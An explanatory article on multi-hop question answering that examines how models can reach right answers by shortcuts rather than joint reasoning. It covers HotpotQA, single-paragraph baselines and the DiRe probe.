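# Testing multi-hop question answering by removing supporting facts: joint reasoning or shortcuts?

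## What is joint reasoning over several facts, and what counts as a shortcut?

Multi-hop question answering is a natural language processing task in which a system has to combine two or more facts from a text to answer a question. For example, "When was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" requires one fact that identifies the singer as Thom Yorke and another that gives his date of birth. Neither is enough alone. Each step is called a hop, and is usually a smaller question that a single fact can answer. Researchers write these questions to find out whether a system can connect pieces of information or only spots sentences that resemble the question. A system can get the right answer either way, so since about 2019 researchers have also tested systems by removing one of the facts and checking whether the answer changes.

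The system usually receives a question and a set of paragraphs, called the context. The dataset's makers mark the paragraphs or sentences a reader needs to answer the question as supporting facts. The other paragraphs are distractors, which make the supporting facts harder to find. The answer is normally a short stretch of words from the context, or "yes" or "no".

Most of this work relies on two scores that Rajpurkar and colleagues defined in *SQuAD* (2016), an earlier dataset whose questions mostly need a single passage. Exact match gives credit only if the system's answer is identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and articles. Answer F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Suppose the reference is "pygmy chimpanzee" and the system returns "the pygmy chimpanzee ape". Exact match is 0. After "the" is dropped, two of the system's three words are correct (precision 2/3) and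 both reference words appear (recall 1), so F1 is 2 × (2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8.

### HotpotQA

The argument about shortcuts developed largely around one dataset, *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018). Yang and colleagues showed crowd workers pairs of opening paragraphs from Wikipedia articles and asked them to write questions that needed both paragraphs to answer. The workers wrote 112,779 questions and marked the sentences they had relied on. For the development and test sets, Yang and colleagues kept only questions that their baseline models could not answer with confidence.

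In the dataset's distractor setting, the system receives ten paragraphs in shuffled order. Two are the supporting paragraphs the worker saw when writing the question. The other eight are distractors, found by searching Wikipedia with the question as the query, using tf-idf, a method that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. This search came after the question was written, so the workers never saw the distractors. Jiang and Bansal (2019) pointed out in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* that there was therefore no guarantee that both supporting paragraphs were still necessary once the distractors were added.

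HotpotQA has two main kinds of question, bridge and comparison. For a bridge question, Yang and colleagues chose two articles joined by a hyperlink. The subject of the linked article is usually the bridge entity, the unstated middle answer that leads from one hop to the next, like Thom Yorke above. Comparison questions compare two similar things, as in "Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?" Some questions worded as comparisons need only one article. For example, "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" can be answered from the Iron Maiden article alone. Yang and colleagues therefore added yes/no questions, such as whether the two bands come from the same country.

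They also sorted 100 questions from the development and test sets by hand. They classed 42 as chains through a bridge entity and 27 as comparisons, and judged that about 6 needed only one of the two paragraphs. Later researchers, who looked at the questions together with their distractors, estimated that a far larger share needed only one paragraph.

### The bonobo question

The leading example in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) is a question from HotpotQA: what is the former name of the animal whose habitat the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala protects? The answer is "pygmy chimpanzee".

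The intended solution has two hops. The first is to identify the animal that the reserve protects. One supporting paragraph describes the Lomako Forest Reserve in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, founded in 1991 to protect the habitat of the bonobo. The second hop is to find the bonobo's former name, which is in the other supporting paragraph. The bonobo is the bridge entity, and the word does not appear in the question. A reader who works this way gets "bonobo" from the first paragraph and uses it to decide which paragraph to read next and what to look for there.

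The other eight paragraphs came from a search that matched words like "Réserve Naturelle", so they describe a regional reserve in northern France, a wildlife refuge in Louisiana, and several islands and parks in the French Caribbean. Only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, and it is also the only one that contains the word "formerly". A few others mention animals in passing, but give no former names for them. A system that looks for an animal with a former name can therefore answer "pygmy chimpanzee" without identifying which animal lives at Lomako.

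The question itself is fine, and it would need both hops if eight paragraphs about other renamed animals replaced the ones about nature reserves. Min and colleagues' main point is that whether a question requires several hops depends as much on the evidence that comes with it as on its wording.

In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue that joint reasoning requires at least that information from one supporting fact influence how the system selects and uses another. Their example asks which country became independent in the year the cold war began. A system that reasons jointly finds the year, 1947, and uses it to pick India. In what they call disconnected reasoning, the system instead looks for any country with an independence date and, separately, for any mention of the cold war's start. It finds both of the right paragraphs and the right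 answer without comparing the two years.

This condition is only a minimum. It allows a system to find one fact in isolation, since the search has to begin somewhere, as long as that fact then helps it find the other. It doesn't specify what else would make a combination of facts meaningful, because Trivedi and colleagues thought the answer varied with the question. Here, joint reasoning means meeting this minimum by using information from one supporting fact to select or use another. A shortcut is any route to the right answer that skips at least one intended hop.

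### Four routes to a right answer

The most studied alternative to joint reasoning is using a cue in the context. In the bonobo case, the cue is the type of thing wanted, an animal. In other cases, it is wording shared by the question and the sentence containing the answer. *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning* (Chen and Durrett, 2019) includes a question about the city where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The intended chain goes from the family to the Oberoi Group and then to Delhi. But the sentence that mentions Delhi also contains "hotel company" and "head office", so a system can pick it out by those words alone.

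Jiang and Bansal showed a model relying on a cue of this sort. In their example, the question is what the father of the goalkeeper Kasper Schmeichel was voted by the football body IFFHS in 1992. A model can find "World's Best Goalkeeper" by matching the words "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992", without identifying the father. Their model answered correctly. Jiang and Bansal then added an invented paragraph about somebody else, whom the IFFHS had voted "World's Best Defender", and the model switched to that answer. The original answer was still in the context and still correct, so the model seems to have been matching words.

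Some cues are in the question itself, so no distractor can remove them. Min and colleagues give the example of a question about the American industrialist who founded Kaiser Ventures and is known as the father of modern American shipbuilding. The company had only one founder, so the question can be answered without the part about shipbuilding.

A third route is to use a second copy of the evidence, in a paragraph not marked as supporting. Trivedi and colleagues found such a copy in a HotpotQA question on whether Greg Costikyan has the same profession as John Dolmayan. The marked paragraph on Dolmayan describes him as a drummer, but a distractor about the band System of a Down also lists him on drums. This route is hard to classify as joint reasoning or a shortcut, because a system that takes it may be joining facts correctly, but not the annotated ones. It is probably uncommon in HotpotQA.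 Trivedi and colleagues had crowd workers check 115 distractors, and only 2 could stand in for a supporting paragraph.

The last route is parametric knowledge, which is what a model learned in training rather than from the supplied text. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, observed two forms of it in large language models that answered correctly from inadequate contexts. Sometimes the model had learned the whole answer in training, and sometimes only the missing hop. One question asks for the role that an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The context listed the film's actresses but not their sitcom roles, so the model had to supply the role from memory. Even a model that answers purely from memory may not have composed two facts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting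 Shortcuts?* (2024) points out that if a question's subject and its final answer often occur together in the training data, a model can go directly from the subject to the answer.

Current models can still use these shortcuts. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) identify nearly the same three (surface cues, unannotated evidence and recall of the answer) and found that correct answers on HotpotQA usually stayed correct when supporting facts were removed.

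Removing a paragraph should affect the routes differently, and for a bridge question the effect depends a good deal on which paragraph is removed. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Do Multi-hop Readers Dream of Reasoning Chains?*, call the two paragraphs the context passage and the answer passage. For the bonobo question, the Lomako paragraph is the context passage and the bonobo paragraph is the answer passage.

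| Route to "pygmy chimpanzee" | Lomako paragraph removed | Bonobo paragraph removed |
|---|---|---|
| Joint reasoning | Answer lost | Answer lost |
| Cue in the context | Answer survives | Answer lost |
| Second copy of the evidence | Survives if the copy replaces this paragraph | Survives if the copy replaces this paragraph |
| Parametric knowledge, whole answer | Answer survives | Answer survives |
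| Parametric knowledge, one hop | Survives if the model knows what Lomako protects | Survives if the model knows the bonobo's old name |

Only the middle column distinguishes joint reasoning from use of the cue. Removing the bonobo paragraph removes the words "pygmy chimpanzee" from the context, so every system that depends on this text fails, whether it reasoned jointly or used the shortcut. A system that always takes the animal shortcut and never reasons jointly therefore loses the answer in one of the two removals. Averaging over both removals would make it look partly capable of joint reasoning.

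Comparison questions don't have this imbalance, since neither paragraph alone holds the answer. However, Joren and colleagues note that a blind guess on a yes/no question is right half the time, so some answers will still be correct by luck after a removal. Wang and colleagues excluded comparison questions from their analysis because, they say, the field does not regard them as typical multi-hop deduction. A system can look up each band's country separately and compare the two only at the end.

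### Why shortcuts pay

Even a good model may keep using shortcuts, and Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) give a short argument for why in *MuSiQue*, a dataset of questions with two to four hops. Suppose a model gets each hop right with probability p, independently of the others. It then answers a k-hop question correctly by the intended route with probability at most p^k, because it must get every hop right. If it can also answer the last hop without the results of the earlier ones, with probability r, then skipping straight to the last hop succeeds with probability up to r, whatever k is.

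Take p = 0.9 and r = 0.7:

| Hops (k) | Every hop done, 0.9^k | Straight to the last hop, r |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

With two hops, reasoning through every hop scores 11 points higher than the shortcut. The lead shrinks to 3 points with three hops, and with four the shortcut scores higher. A benchmark of four-hop questions with these numbers would rank a model that skips three quarters of the work above one that does all of it, and training for a higher score would also favor the shortcut. Adding hops to make a test harder worsens this problem unless r also falls. Trivedi and colleagues therefore wanted questions for which r is far below p and, in particular, below p^k. For the four-hop questions in the example, r would have to be under 0.66.

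The independence assumption probably makes the shortcut look too good compared with joint reasoning. If a model's errors cluster in the same hard questions, its chance of getting every hop right is higher than p^k, and could in principle be as high as p. However, p^k also leaves out the difficulty of working out what the hops are, which would lower that chance. A real model can also use a cue where there is one and join facts where there isn't, and its overall score will not show this mixture.

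The value of r depends on the context as well as the model. One HotpotQA question is about the satirical novel for which the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* is best known. The author is Kurt Vonnegut, the only person in the context who is best known for a satirical novel, so a competent reader can skip the first hop and still find the answer. Trivedi and colleagues compare this with a question of their own, whose context includes three people, each best known for some novel. A reader who skips the first hop in that question has a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

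### What a removal can show

Suppose a model answers the bonobo question correctly both from the full context and from a partial context without the Lomako paragraph. Unless it guessed luckily, the model did not need that paragraph and had another way to reach the answer. This inference is solid, but it does not show that the model used that other way when it had the full context. A careful person given all ten paragraphs would use the Lomako paragraph, but might just name the only animal mentioned if given the other nine. Trivedi and colleagues made the same reservation in their 2020 paper, writing that good results on their removal test "suggest" joint reasoning and avoiding "guarantee", since a model may behave differently with part of the context than with all of it.

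Tao and colleagues distinguish two ways a fact can be necessary. A fact is conceptually necessary if the answer can't be derived from the rest of the context without it. It is behaviourally necessary for a particular model if that model answers correctly with the fact and fails without it. On a strict reading, the Lomako paragraph is conceptually necessary, because no other paragraph connects the reserve to any animal, but it isn't behaviourally necessary for a model that picks the only animal in the context.

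If a model loses the answer when a supporting paragraph is removed, that is weaker evidence of joint reasoning than keeping the answer is of a shortcut. The removed paragraph may have contained the answer's words, or the deletion may have disrupted the model for reasons unrelated to evidence. Researchers check the second possibility with a control deletion, removing a similar amount of irrelevant text to see whether the model still gives the answer. Even when the model needs both supporting paragraphs to answer, it may not have joined them. For example, a system could check for a paragraph mentioning Lomako, check separately for a paragraph about an animal with a former name, and answer only if it finds both. It would lose the answer under either removal, as the first row of the table predicts for joint reasoning, without ever using the word "bonobo" to connect the two paragraphs.

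## How often is one fact enough to find the answer?

In March 2019 the best multi-hop systems scored almost 70 F1 in HotpotQA's distractor setting. Two teams of researchers each built a model that, by design, could not combine facts, to see how much of that score it could still reach.

### Reading one paragraph at a time

Min and colleagues took BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and trained it further to answer questions from a single paragraph. Their model, single-paragraph BERT, reads the question with each of the ten paragraphs separately. For each paragraph, it picks the most likely answer, which can be a stretch of text, "yes" or "no", and gives a "no answer" score, which should be low if the paragraph contains the answer. It then returns the answer from the paragraph with the lowest "no answer" score.

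In training, the target for this score was 0 for the paragraph containing the answer and 1 for all the others. The model therefore learned to recognise an answer paragraph without reading the others. On the bonobo question, it cannot use the Lomako paragraph to work out which animal to look for, because it scores each paragraph separately and only then compares the scores.

Single-paragraph BERT scored 67.08 F1. The multi-hop systems that Min and colleagues compared it with scored between 66.71 and 69.76, and the baseline from the original HotpotQA paper scored 58.99. The comparison is slightly inexact because BERT's score is for the validation questions and the others are for a hidden test set, although the baseline's scores on the two sets differed by less than a point. BERT was also a stronger reader than the components of some older systems, which could hide some of the F1 lost by reading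 paragraphs separately. But two of the higher-scoring systems also used BERT, and the better one led by less than three points.

Min and colleagues concluded that a single-hop model could answer most HotpotQA questions in this setting. That is probably right, but a score of 67 F1 doesn't mean the model can work out the answers to 67% of the questions. F1 gives credit for partly correct answers, and a model that has narrowed the options to two or three of the right type will sometimes guess correctly. Min and colleagues mentioned such guessing but did not measure it.

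The score is more striking because Yang and colleagues had already tried to keep easy questions out of the validation and test sets. They sampled questions from their most productive crowd workers. If most of a worker's sampled questions needed only one paragraph, they moved all of that worker's questions to the training set, 18,089 in total. Single-paragraph BERT scored 67 points on the questions that remained after this and a further filter for difficulty.

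Min and colleagues also cut each question to five words, starting from the question word. The bonobo question became "What is the former name", which doesn't mention a reserve or an animal. The model still scored 52.13 F1 on these shortened questions, so for many of them, a rough indication of the type of answer was enough.

The model did much worse when it had to search all of Wikipedia for its paragraphs, scoring 38.40 F1 against 48.87 for the best multi-hop system. Much of the loss came from the search. For example, a search for the words of the bonobo question does not find the paragraph about bonobos, because the word "bonobo" is not in the question. The drop therefore does not show that enough distractors force a system to reason. With 500 retrieved paragraphs the model scored 39.12, and when Min and colleagues added the two supporting paragraphs, it scored 53.12. That is about 14 points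 below its score with eight distractors, so the model could still find many answers one paragraph at a time.

### People with a paragraph missing

The same researchers ran a version of the test on people. They gave graduate students in natural language processing 200 bridge questions, each with nine of its ten paragraphs, leaving out the supporting paragraph that did not contain the answer. Other people answered the same questions with all ten paragraphs.

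People who were given all ten paragraphs scored 87.37 F1. Those who were given nine, with one that the dataset marks as necessary removed, scored 82.06, about five points lower.

This result is useful because it doesn't depend on any quirk of BERT. However, people also bring their own knowledge, and the study could not separate that from elimination among the paragraphs they were given. The two scores come from different people, so differences between the groups could have made the gap larger or smaller.

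### Which questions need both paragraphs?

Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions by hand, looking at each one with its distractors, to find out why one paragraph was so often enough.

| Type | Share | Example | Why one paragraph is or isn't enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs several hops | 27% | In what city is the university where Ralph Hefferline was a psychology professor? | The distractors include several other universities |
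| Weak distractors | 35% | What government position did the actress who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell* hold? | Only one actress in the context held a government position |
| Redundant evidence | 26% | Which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures? | The company had only one founder |
| Not compositional | 8% | When did Poison release the album "Shut Up, Make Love"? | One sentence contains everything |

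The remaining 4% were excluded because their marked answers were wrong or ambiguous. By this count, 69 of the 100 questions needed only one hop.

Yang and colleagues had put the figure at about 6 in 100. The samples differ somewhat, since theirs included comparison questions, but most of the disagreement seems to be about what it means to need a paragraph. The two teams roughly agree on how many questions are simple as written (6% and 8%). The 35% with weak distractors look like proper two-hop questions until someone reads the other eight paragraphs. The 26% with redundant evidence don't depend on the distractors, so here Min and colleagues were applying a stricter standard, under which a question is single-hop if a reader can ignore half of it and still get the answer.

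Better distractors could therefore make the 35% require multi-hop reasoning, but not the 26%. Even for the 35% this is hard, because single-paragraph BERT recovered most of its score after retraining on distractors chosen to mislead it.

The hand count is also hard to reconcile with the human scores. If people still scored about 87 on the single-hop questions without the missing paragraph, their overall score of 82 means they scored nearly 70 on the questions that supposedly needed both paragraphs. This is a rough calculation from two different samples, but it suggests that people often guessed well or knew the missing fact. It's also possible that the hand count's figure of 27% for questions needing both paragraphs is too high.

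Comparison questions held up better. Min and colleagues sorted them automatically, with rules that looked at the kind of comparison each one asked for:

| Type | Share | Example | Single-paragraph BERT, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs several hops | 45% | Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively? | 54.46 |
| Depends on the context | 36% | Are *Hot Rod* and *The Memory of Our People* both magazines? | 56.16 |
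| Needs one hop | 17% | Which writer was from England, Henry Roth or Robert Erskine Childers? | 70.54 |

Whether one fact is enough to answer the question about two magazines depends on the context. If *Hot Rod* is not a magazine, the answer is "no", but a "yes" requires checking both. The question about the English writer has the same flaw as the Iron Maiden question.

The model scored around 55 on the 81% of comparison questions in the first two rows. That is close to chance, because most comparison questions have two possible answers. Its high overall score came mainly from bridge questions, which are also more common.

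### Reading one sentence at a time

Chen and Durrett published a similar test in the same year, with a tighter restriction. Their sentence-factored model scores each sentence separately against the question and picks the one with the highest score. The choice is correct if that sentence contains the answer, so the model never has to produce the answer itself.

Chen and Durrett tried this on HotpotQA and on WikiHop, a multiple-choice dataset that Welbl and colleagues released in 2018. A WikiHop question consists of an entity and a relation, such as a person and "employer", and the system reads several documents and chooses the other entity from a list of candidates. For comparison, they included SQuAD, where few questions need more than one hop. They built a simple version of the model and a stronger one that matches the question against the individual words of each sentence.

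| Correct sentence chosen | WikiHop | HotpotQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 6.5% | 5.4% | 22.1% |
| Simple model | 60.9% | 45.4% | 70.0% |
| Stronger model | 66.1% | 57.2% | 88.0% |

The stronger model found the answer sentence for more than half of the questions in each multi-hop dataset. It did better on SQuAD, as one would expect if some multi-hop questions need a second sentence. But the 31-point gap between SQuAD and HotpotQA doesn't measure how many do, because finding the right sentence is also easier on SQuAD, where a random choice is right four times as often.

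Choosing a sentence is also easier than answering the question. Chen and Durrett warned that the test could overestimate what a model without multi-hop reasoning would score on HotpotQA, because a sentence sometimes contains several plausible answers and the reader needs another sentence to choose between them. They thought such cases were a minority. In a talk about the paper, they reported that a sentence-factored model that has to produce the answer scored 50.8 F1 on HotpotQA, 8 points below an ordinary model of similar design and 17 to 19 below the best systems they listed. Splitting the text into sentences thus lowers the score much more than splitting it into paragraphs, though the two models also differ in other ways, most obviously because only one uses BERT.

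### Removing the question or the context

Single-paragraph BERT and the sentence-factored model are both given the whole question and the whole context, but never all at once. Other baselines withhold the question or the passage entirely. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, trained such models on several earlier datasets. On 14 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a dataset of short artificial stories, a model given only the passage answered more than half of the questions correctly. SQuAD appeared better constructed in these tests.

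For each of these baselines, the researcher removes part of the input from every example, trains a new model on what remains, and tests it on examples with the same part missing. If the new model does well, the remaining input must contain clues to the answer.

Chen and Durrett removed all the documents from WikiHop, leaving only the question and the list of candidates. Their model chose correctly 59.7% of the time, while three published systems that used the documents scored 56.0%, 62.8% and 64.8%. In one example, the question is about a person's employer, and only one candidate is an organisation. HotpotQA has no candidate lists, but when they made a ten-option version, a model without the documents scored 68.0% and one with them scored 70.0%. They had picked the wrong options at random from the entities in the documents, so more carefully chosen options could have made the questions harder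 to answer without the documents. Still, they advised against multiple choice for multi-hop questions because the options reveal so much about the answer.

The MuSiQue paper has the fullest comparison. Trivedi and colleagues trained three restricted models on each of three datasets, which were HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA. Ho and colleagues published 2WikiMultihopQA in 2020 and built it by combining facts according to a limited set of handwritten rules. The one-paragraph model selects the paragraph that looks most likely to contain the answer, then answers from it alone. The last row of the table shows a model of nearly the same design that can select several paragraphs and read them together. All scores are answer F1.

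| What the model reads | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| Context only | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Question and one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Question and several paragraphs | 74.9 | 79.5 | 47.3 |

Trivedi and colleagues used about 20,000 training questions from each dataset, because MuSiQue has no more than that. Their HotpotQA scores are therefore not directly comparable with the 2019 scores, which came from models trained on several times as much data.

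The oddest result is the 50.1 that a model scored on 2WikiMultihopQA without seeing the question. Trivedi and colleagues also had this context-only model pick out the supporting paragraphs, and it scored 92.0 F1 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 67.6 on HotpotQA. The supporting paragraphs must therefore look different from the distractors in some way unrelated to the question. Once a model has found them, the handwritten rules could probably have produced only a few questions from them, so the model can guess the answer to the most likely one. On MuSiQue, whose distractors are paragraphs that support other questions, the same kind of model scored 0.

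In absolute terms, MuSiQue is far more resistant to one-paragraph shortcuts than the other two datasets, but it is also harder for every model, with 20 paragraphs instead of ten and up to four hops. It is an improvement in relative terms too, but the one-paragraph model still reached 68% of the several-paragraph model's score on MuSiQue, compared with 76% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 87% on HotpotQA. Later models also bypass the intended hops in other ways. Tao and colleagues report that when current language models answered a MuSiQue question correctly, removing intended evidence made them answer incorrectly only 27.4% of the time on average.

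The way MuSiQue was built is another reason to be cautious about the low scores. Trivedi and colleagues discarded candidate questions that trained models could answer with key information missing, and their restricted baselines include the same type of model used for this filtering. Such models were likely to do badly on the remaining questions. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the general problem that a baseline's failure rules out only clues that were in its input and that it was able to use.

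Their demonstration uses natural language inference, a task where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Feng and colleagues put one code word in each sentence and chose the words so that the label could be worked out from the pair but not from either word alone. A model can then score 100% without understanding either sentence, even though it would do no better than chance if it read only one. They also found a milder case in real data, where a model that read only the hypothesis got 70.1% right on a standard dataset, and 74.6% when it was also given the last noun of the premise. With that noun, the model solved 15% of the examples that had seemed to need the whole premise. A multi-hop dataset could have the same weakness if a model can combine clues from two paragraphs without using one to interpret the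 other, and a baseline that reads only one paragraph would not detect this.

### What a model can ignore and what it does ignore

The conclusion about the dataset is much firmer when a restricted model succeeds than when it fails. Single-paragraph BERT can't join paragraphs, so its correct answers, apart from lucky guesses, show that many HotpotQA questions can be answered without joining them. Multi-hop systems with similar scores may still have been joining paragraphs.

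Suppose a restricted model gets 67 of 100 questions right and an unrestricted one gets 70. The two could share as few as 37 correct answers or as many as 67, so the unrestricted model got between 3 and 33 questions right that the restricted one missed. On the questions both got right, the unrestricted model may have used the shortcut or reasoned through both hops. The three-question difference in their scores is therefore not a reliable measure of how much joint reasoning contributes.

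Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare training a model on partial inputs to training a person. They say a person would have to learn tricks if the examples lacked the relevant context, but might learn to do the task properly if the examples were complete.

They checked this for natural language inference. First they found examples that a simpler model had got right using either only one part of the input or only the words and short phrases that appeared in it. Then they rewrote the other part by hand so that the correct label changed. In one example, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise contradicts this, because she is walking an ox through a green field. In the rewritten premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara. A model that relied on the hypothesis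 alone would still predict "contradiction".

On 600 such rewrites, a model trained on the full input mostly changed its answer correctly, so it usually didn't rely on the shortcut in the data. It was right on 75% to 90% of examples for seven of the eight kinds of change, but on only 42% when a neutral pair was changed into one where the premise implies the hypothesis.

This is encouraging for unrestricted models, but it comes from one model family and a task with two or three short sentences. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test on ten datasets in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* and got more mixed results. They replaced one part of the input with the same part from an unrelated example and counted how often the model changed its prediction. Whether models relied on the remaining part alone varied mainly with the dataset.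 Giving GPT-3 more worked examples made it more accurate but less sensitive to the swap, so accuracy can rise even as a model relies more on shortcuts.

None of those ten datasets was multi-hop, so neither study settles how the HotpotQA systems of 2019 reached their answers. Trivedi and colleagues made this point in 2020, writing that earlier work had shown that models using shortcuts can score well, but not how much the models of the time relied on them. To find out, they had to test the unrestricted models themselves, which they did with the DiRe probe.

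## How does the DiRe probe measure what a model can score without joining facts?

Trivedi and colleagues designed the DiRe ("disconnected reasoning") probe for ordinary trained models that read all their paragraphs together. An earlier draft of the paper, *Measuring and Reducing Non-Multifact Reasoning in Multi-hop Question Answering* (2020), calls this "non-multifact reasoning". A researcher removes one part of the evidence, then restores it and removes the rest, recording the model's output each time. If simply combining the two outputs gives the right result, the model could have reached it without joining the two parts. The researcher doesn't need to look inside the model, so the probe works on any system that gives a confidence with each answer.

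### Two runs for every question

In the cold war question, one supporting fact gives the year the war began, and the other gives the year India became independent. In Trivedi and colleagues' example, the distractors mention a second country's independence, without a date, and a different war, which began in 1950. The model has to name the country and mark the supporting facts.

In one run, the researcher deletes the cold war fact. A model that doesn't connect the facts still names India, the only country in the context with an independence date, and marks the India fact as supporting. In the other run, the researcher restores the cold war fact and deletes the India fact. The model marks the cold war fact because nothing else in the context mentions the cold war. It can no longer find India, so it names another country, probably with little confidence.

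The researcher then combines the two runs by fixed rules. She keeps the answer with the higher confidence, which is India. She also keeps every supporting fact the model marked in either run, which gives the cold war fact and the India fact. The combined answer and supporting facts are both right, although the model never saw the two facts together.

Disconnected reasoning is reaching the right output by simply combining outputs from partial contexts that the model processed separately. Formally, a model meets the DiRe condition on a question if the supporting facts can be split into two non-empty parts so that its output with one part removed and its output with the other removed combine trivially into the right output.

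The condition depends heavily on the word "trivially", because a cleverer rule, such as comparing the years from each run, would join the facts for the model. Comparing two confidences or pooling two lists requires no understanding of the facts.

Combining the runs also solves a problem with averaging over single removals. Averaging gives some credit for joint reasoning to a system that always takes the animal shortcut in the bonobo question, while the DiRe probe normally gives it none. The system's confident answer from the run without the Lomako paragraph should beat its guess from the run without the bonobo paragraph, so it meets the condition.

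### Questions with three or more facts

Two facts can be split into two parts in only one way. Three facts can be split in three ways, and the researcher has to try them all because a model can join some of the facts and skip the others.

Suppose a question about an invented novel is "Who is the mayor of the town where the author of *The Salt Road* was born?" Three facts give the novel's author, her birthplace, and that town's mayor. The distractors describe the mayors of two other towns but don't mention any other author's birthplace. A model can therefore skip the authorship fact, take the only author whose birthplace is in the context, and find the mayor of that town. It joins two facts but never uses the novel's title.

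| Split | One run keeps | The other run keeps | Right mayor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship apart from the rest | Birthplace, mayor | Authorship | Yes |
| Birthplace apart from the rest | Authorship, mayor | Birthplace | No, except by luck |
| Mayor apart from the rest | Authorship, birthplace | Mayor | No, except by luck |

The model needs the birthplace and the mayor in the same context, and only one of the three splits keeps them together. A researcher who tried only the other two splits would wrongly conclude that the model uses all three facts. Trivedi and colleagues make the same argument with their own three-fact question, in which a model connects two facts and finds the third separately.

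The number of splits grows quickly with the number of facts. Each of n facts can go into either part, which makes 2^n arrangements. Two of these leave one part empty, and the rest count each split twice, because swapping the two parts gives the same split. This leaves (2^n − 2)/2 = 2^(n−1) − 1 splits, which is 1 for two facts, 3 for three and 7 for four. Every split takes two runs, so a four-fact question needs 14 runs.

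The probe score for a question, p(q), is the highest score that any split achieves:

p(q) = the maximum, over all splits, of the score of the combined output

DiRe takes the maximum over splits because one successful split is enough to meet the condition. This gives the model more chances to succeed by luck on questions with more supporting facts, since they can be split in more ways. Suppose each split has an independent 20% chance of producing a correct combined output by luck. The chance that at least one split succeeds is then 20% with two facts, 49% with three and 79% with four. Real splits share facts and distractors, so their results are not independent and the true increase is smaller, but the increase still makes DiRe scores hard to compare between questions with different numbers of facts. HotpotQA avoids this problem because every question has exactly two supporting paragraphs.

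### From single questions to a score

The researcher also needs the model's ordinary score on each question, s(q), which comes from the full context. The DiRe score is the average over all questions of the smaller of the two numbers:

DiRe score = average of min(s(q), p(q))

The rest of the model's score is the remainder, which Trivedi and colleagues attribute to joint reasoning:

remainder = average of s(q) − DiRe score

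With exact match, the minimum means that a question counts towards the DiRe score only if the model gets it right both in the probe and in the full context. With F1, which gives partial credit, a question that scores 0.8 in the full context and 0.5 in the probe adds 0.5 to the DiRe total and 0.3 to the remainder.

Three invented questions illustrate this. They ask which instrument an orchestra's founder played, where a bridge's designer was born, and when a novel's publisher closed. Each question has a linking fact that identifies the person or company and an answer fact that contains the answer. The numbers are the model's confidences.

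| Question (right answer) | Full context | Without the linking fact | Without the answer fact | Combined answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestra (cello) | cello | cello, 0.80 | violin, 0.30 | cello |
| Bridge (Ashby) | Ashby | Ashby, 0.45 | Calder, 0.60 | Calder |
| Publisher (1974) | 1968 | 1974, 0.70 | 1951, 0.20 | 1974 |

Scoring the answers by exact match gives:

| Question | Full context, s(q) | Probe, p(q) | Smaller of the two | Left over |
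|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestra | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bridge | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Publisher | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 66.7% | 66.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The probe succeeds on the orchestra question, so that correct answer counts as disconnected reasoning. On the bridge question, the wrong answer has the higher confidence, so the probe fails and the correct full-context answer goes into the remainder. On the publisher question, the model gives the right year when the linking fact is missing but answers incorrectly with the full context, perhaps because the extra paragraph mentions another date. Because the full-context answer is wrong, the question adds nothing to either total.

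If the researcher subtracted one average from the other without first taking the minimum for each question, the result would be 66.7 − 66.7 = 0, because the lucky answer to the publisher question would cancel out the bridge question.

The bridge question also shows a weakness in the combination rule. The model named Ashby without the linking fact, so it evidently didn't need that fact, but the question is still included in the remainder as joint reasoning. Whether the probe detects a shortcut can therefore depend on how confident the model is when the context doesn't contain the answer.

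### What the probe found on HotpotQA

Trivedi and colleagues applied the probe to two models. The newer was the smaller "base" version of XLNet, a language model that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Google released in 2019. Trivedi and colleagues chose XLNet because it can handle long inputs. They joined the ten paragraphs of each HotpotQA question into one text, with a marker before every paragraph and sentence, and trained the model to identify the answer, the supporting sentences and the supporting paragraphs. They also put the words "yes" and "no" at the start of the text so the model could select them as answers.

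The older model was a new version of HotpotQA's original baseline, a recurrent neural network (RNN), which processes text one word at a time. It scored 60.2 answer F1 with the full context, slightly more than the original.

XLNet scored 71.9 and its DiRe score was 54.4, so it could have reached about three quarters of its score by disconnected reasoning. The remaining 17.5 points roughly matched the RNN's remainder. XLNet's lead of nearly 12 points over the RNN therefore consisted almost entirely of points that the probe could reproduce from partial contexts.

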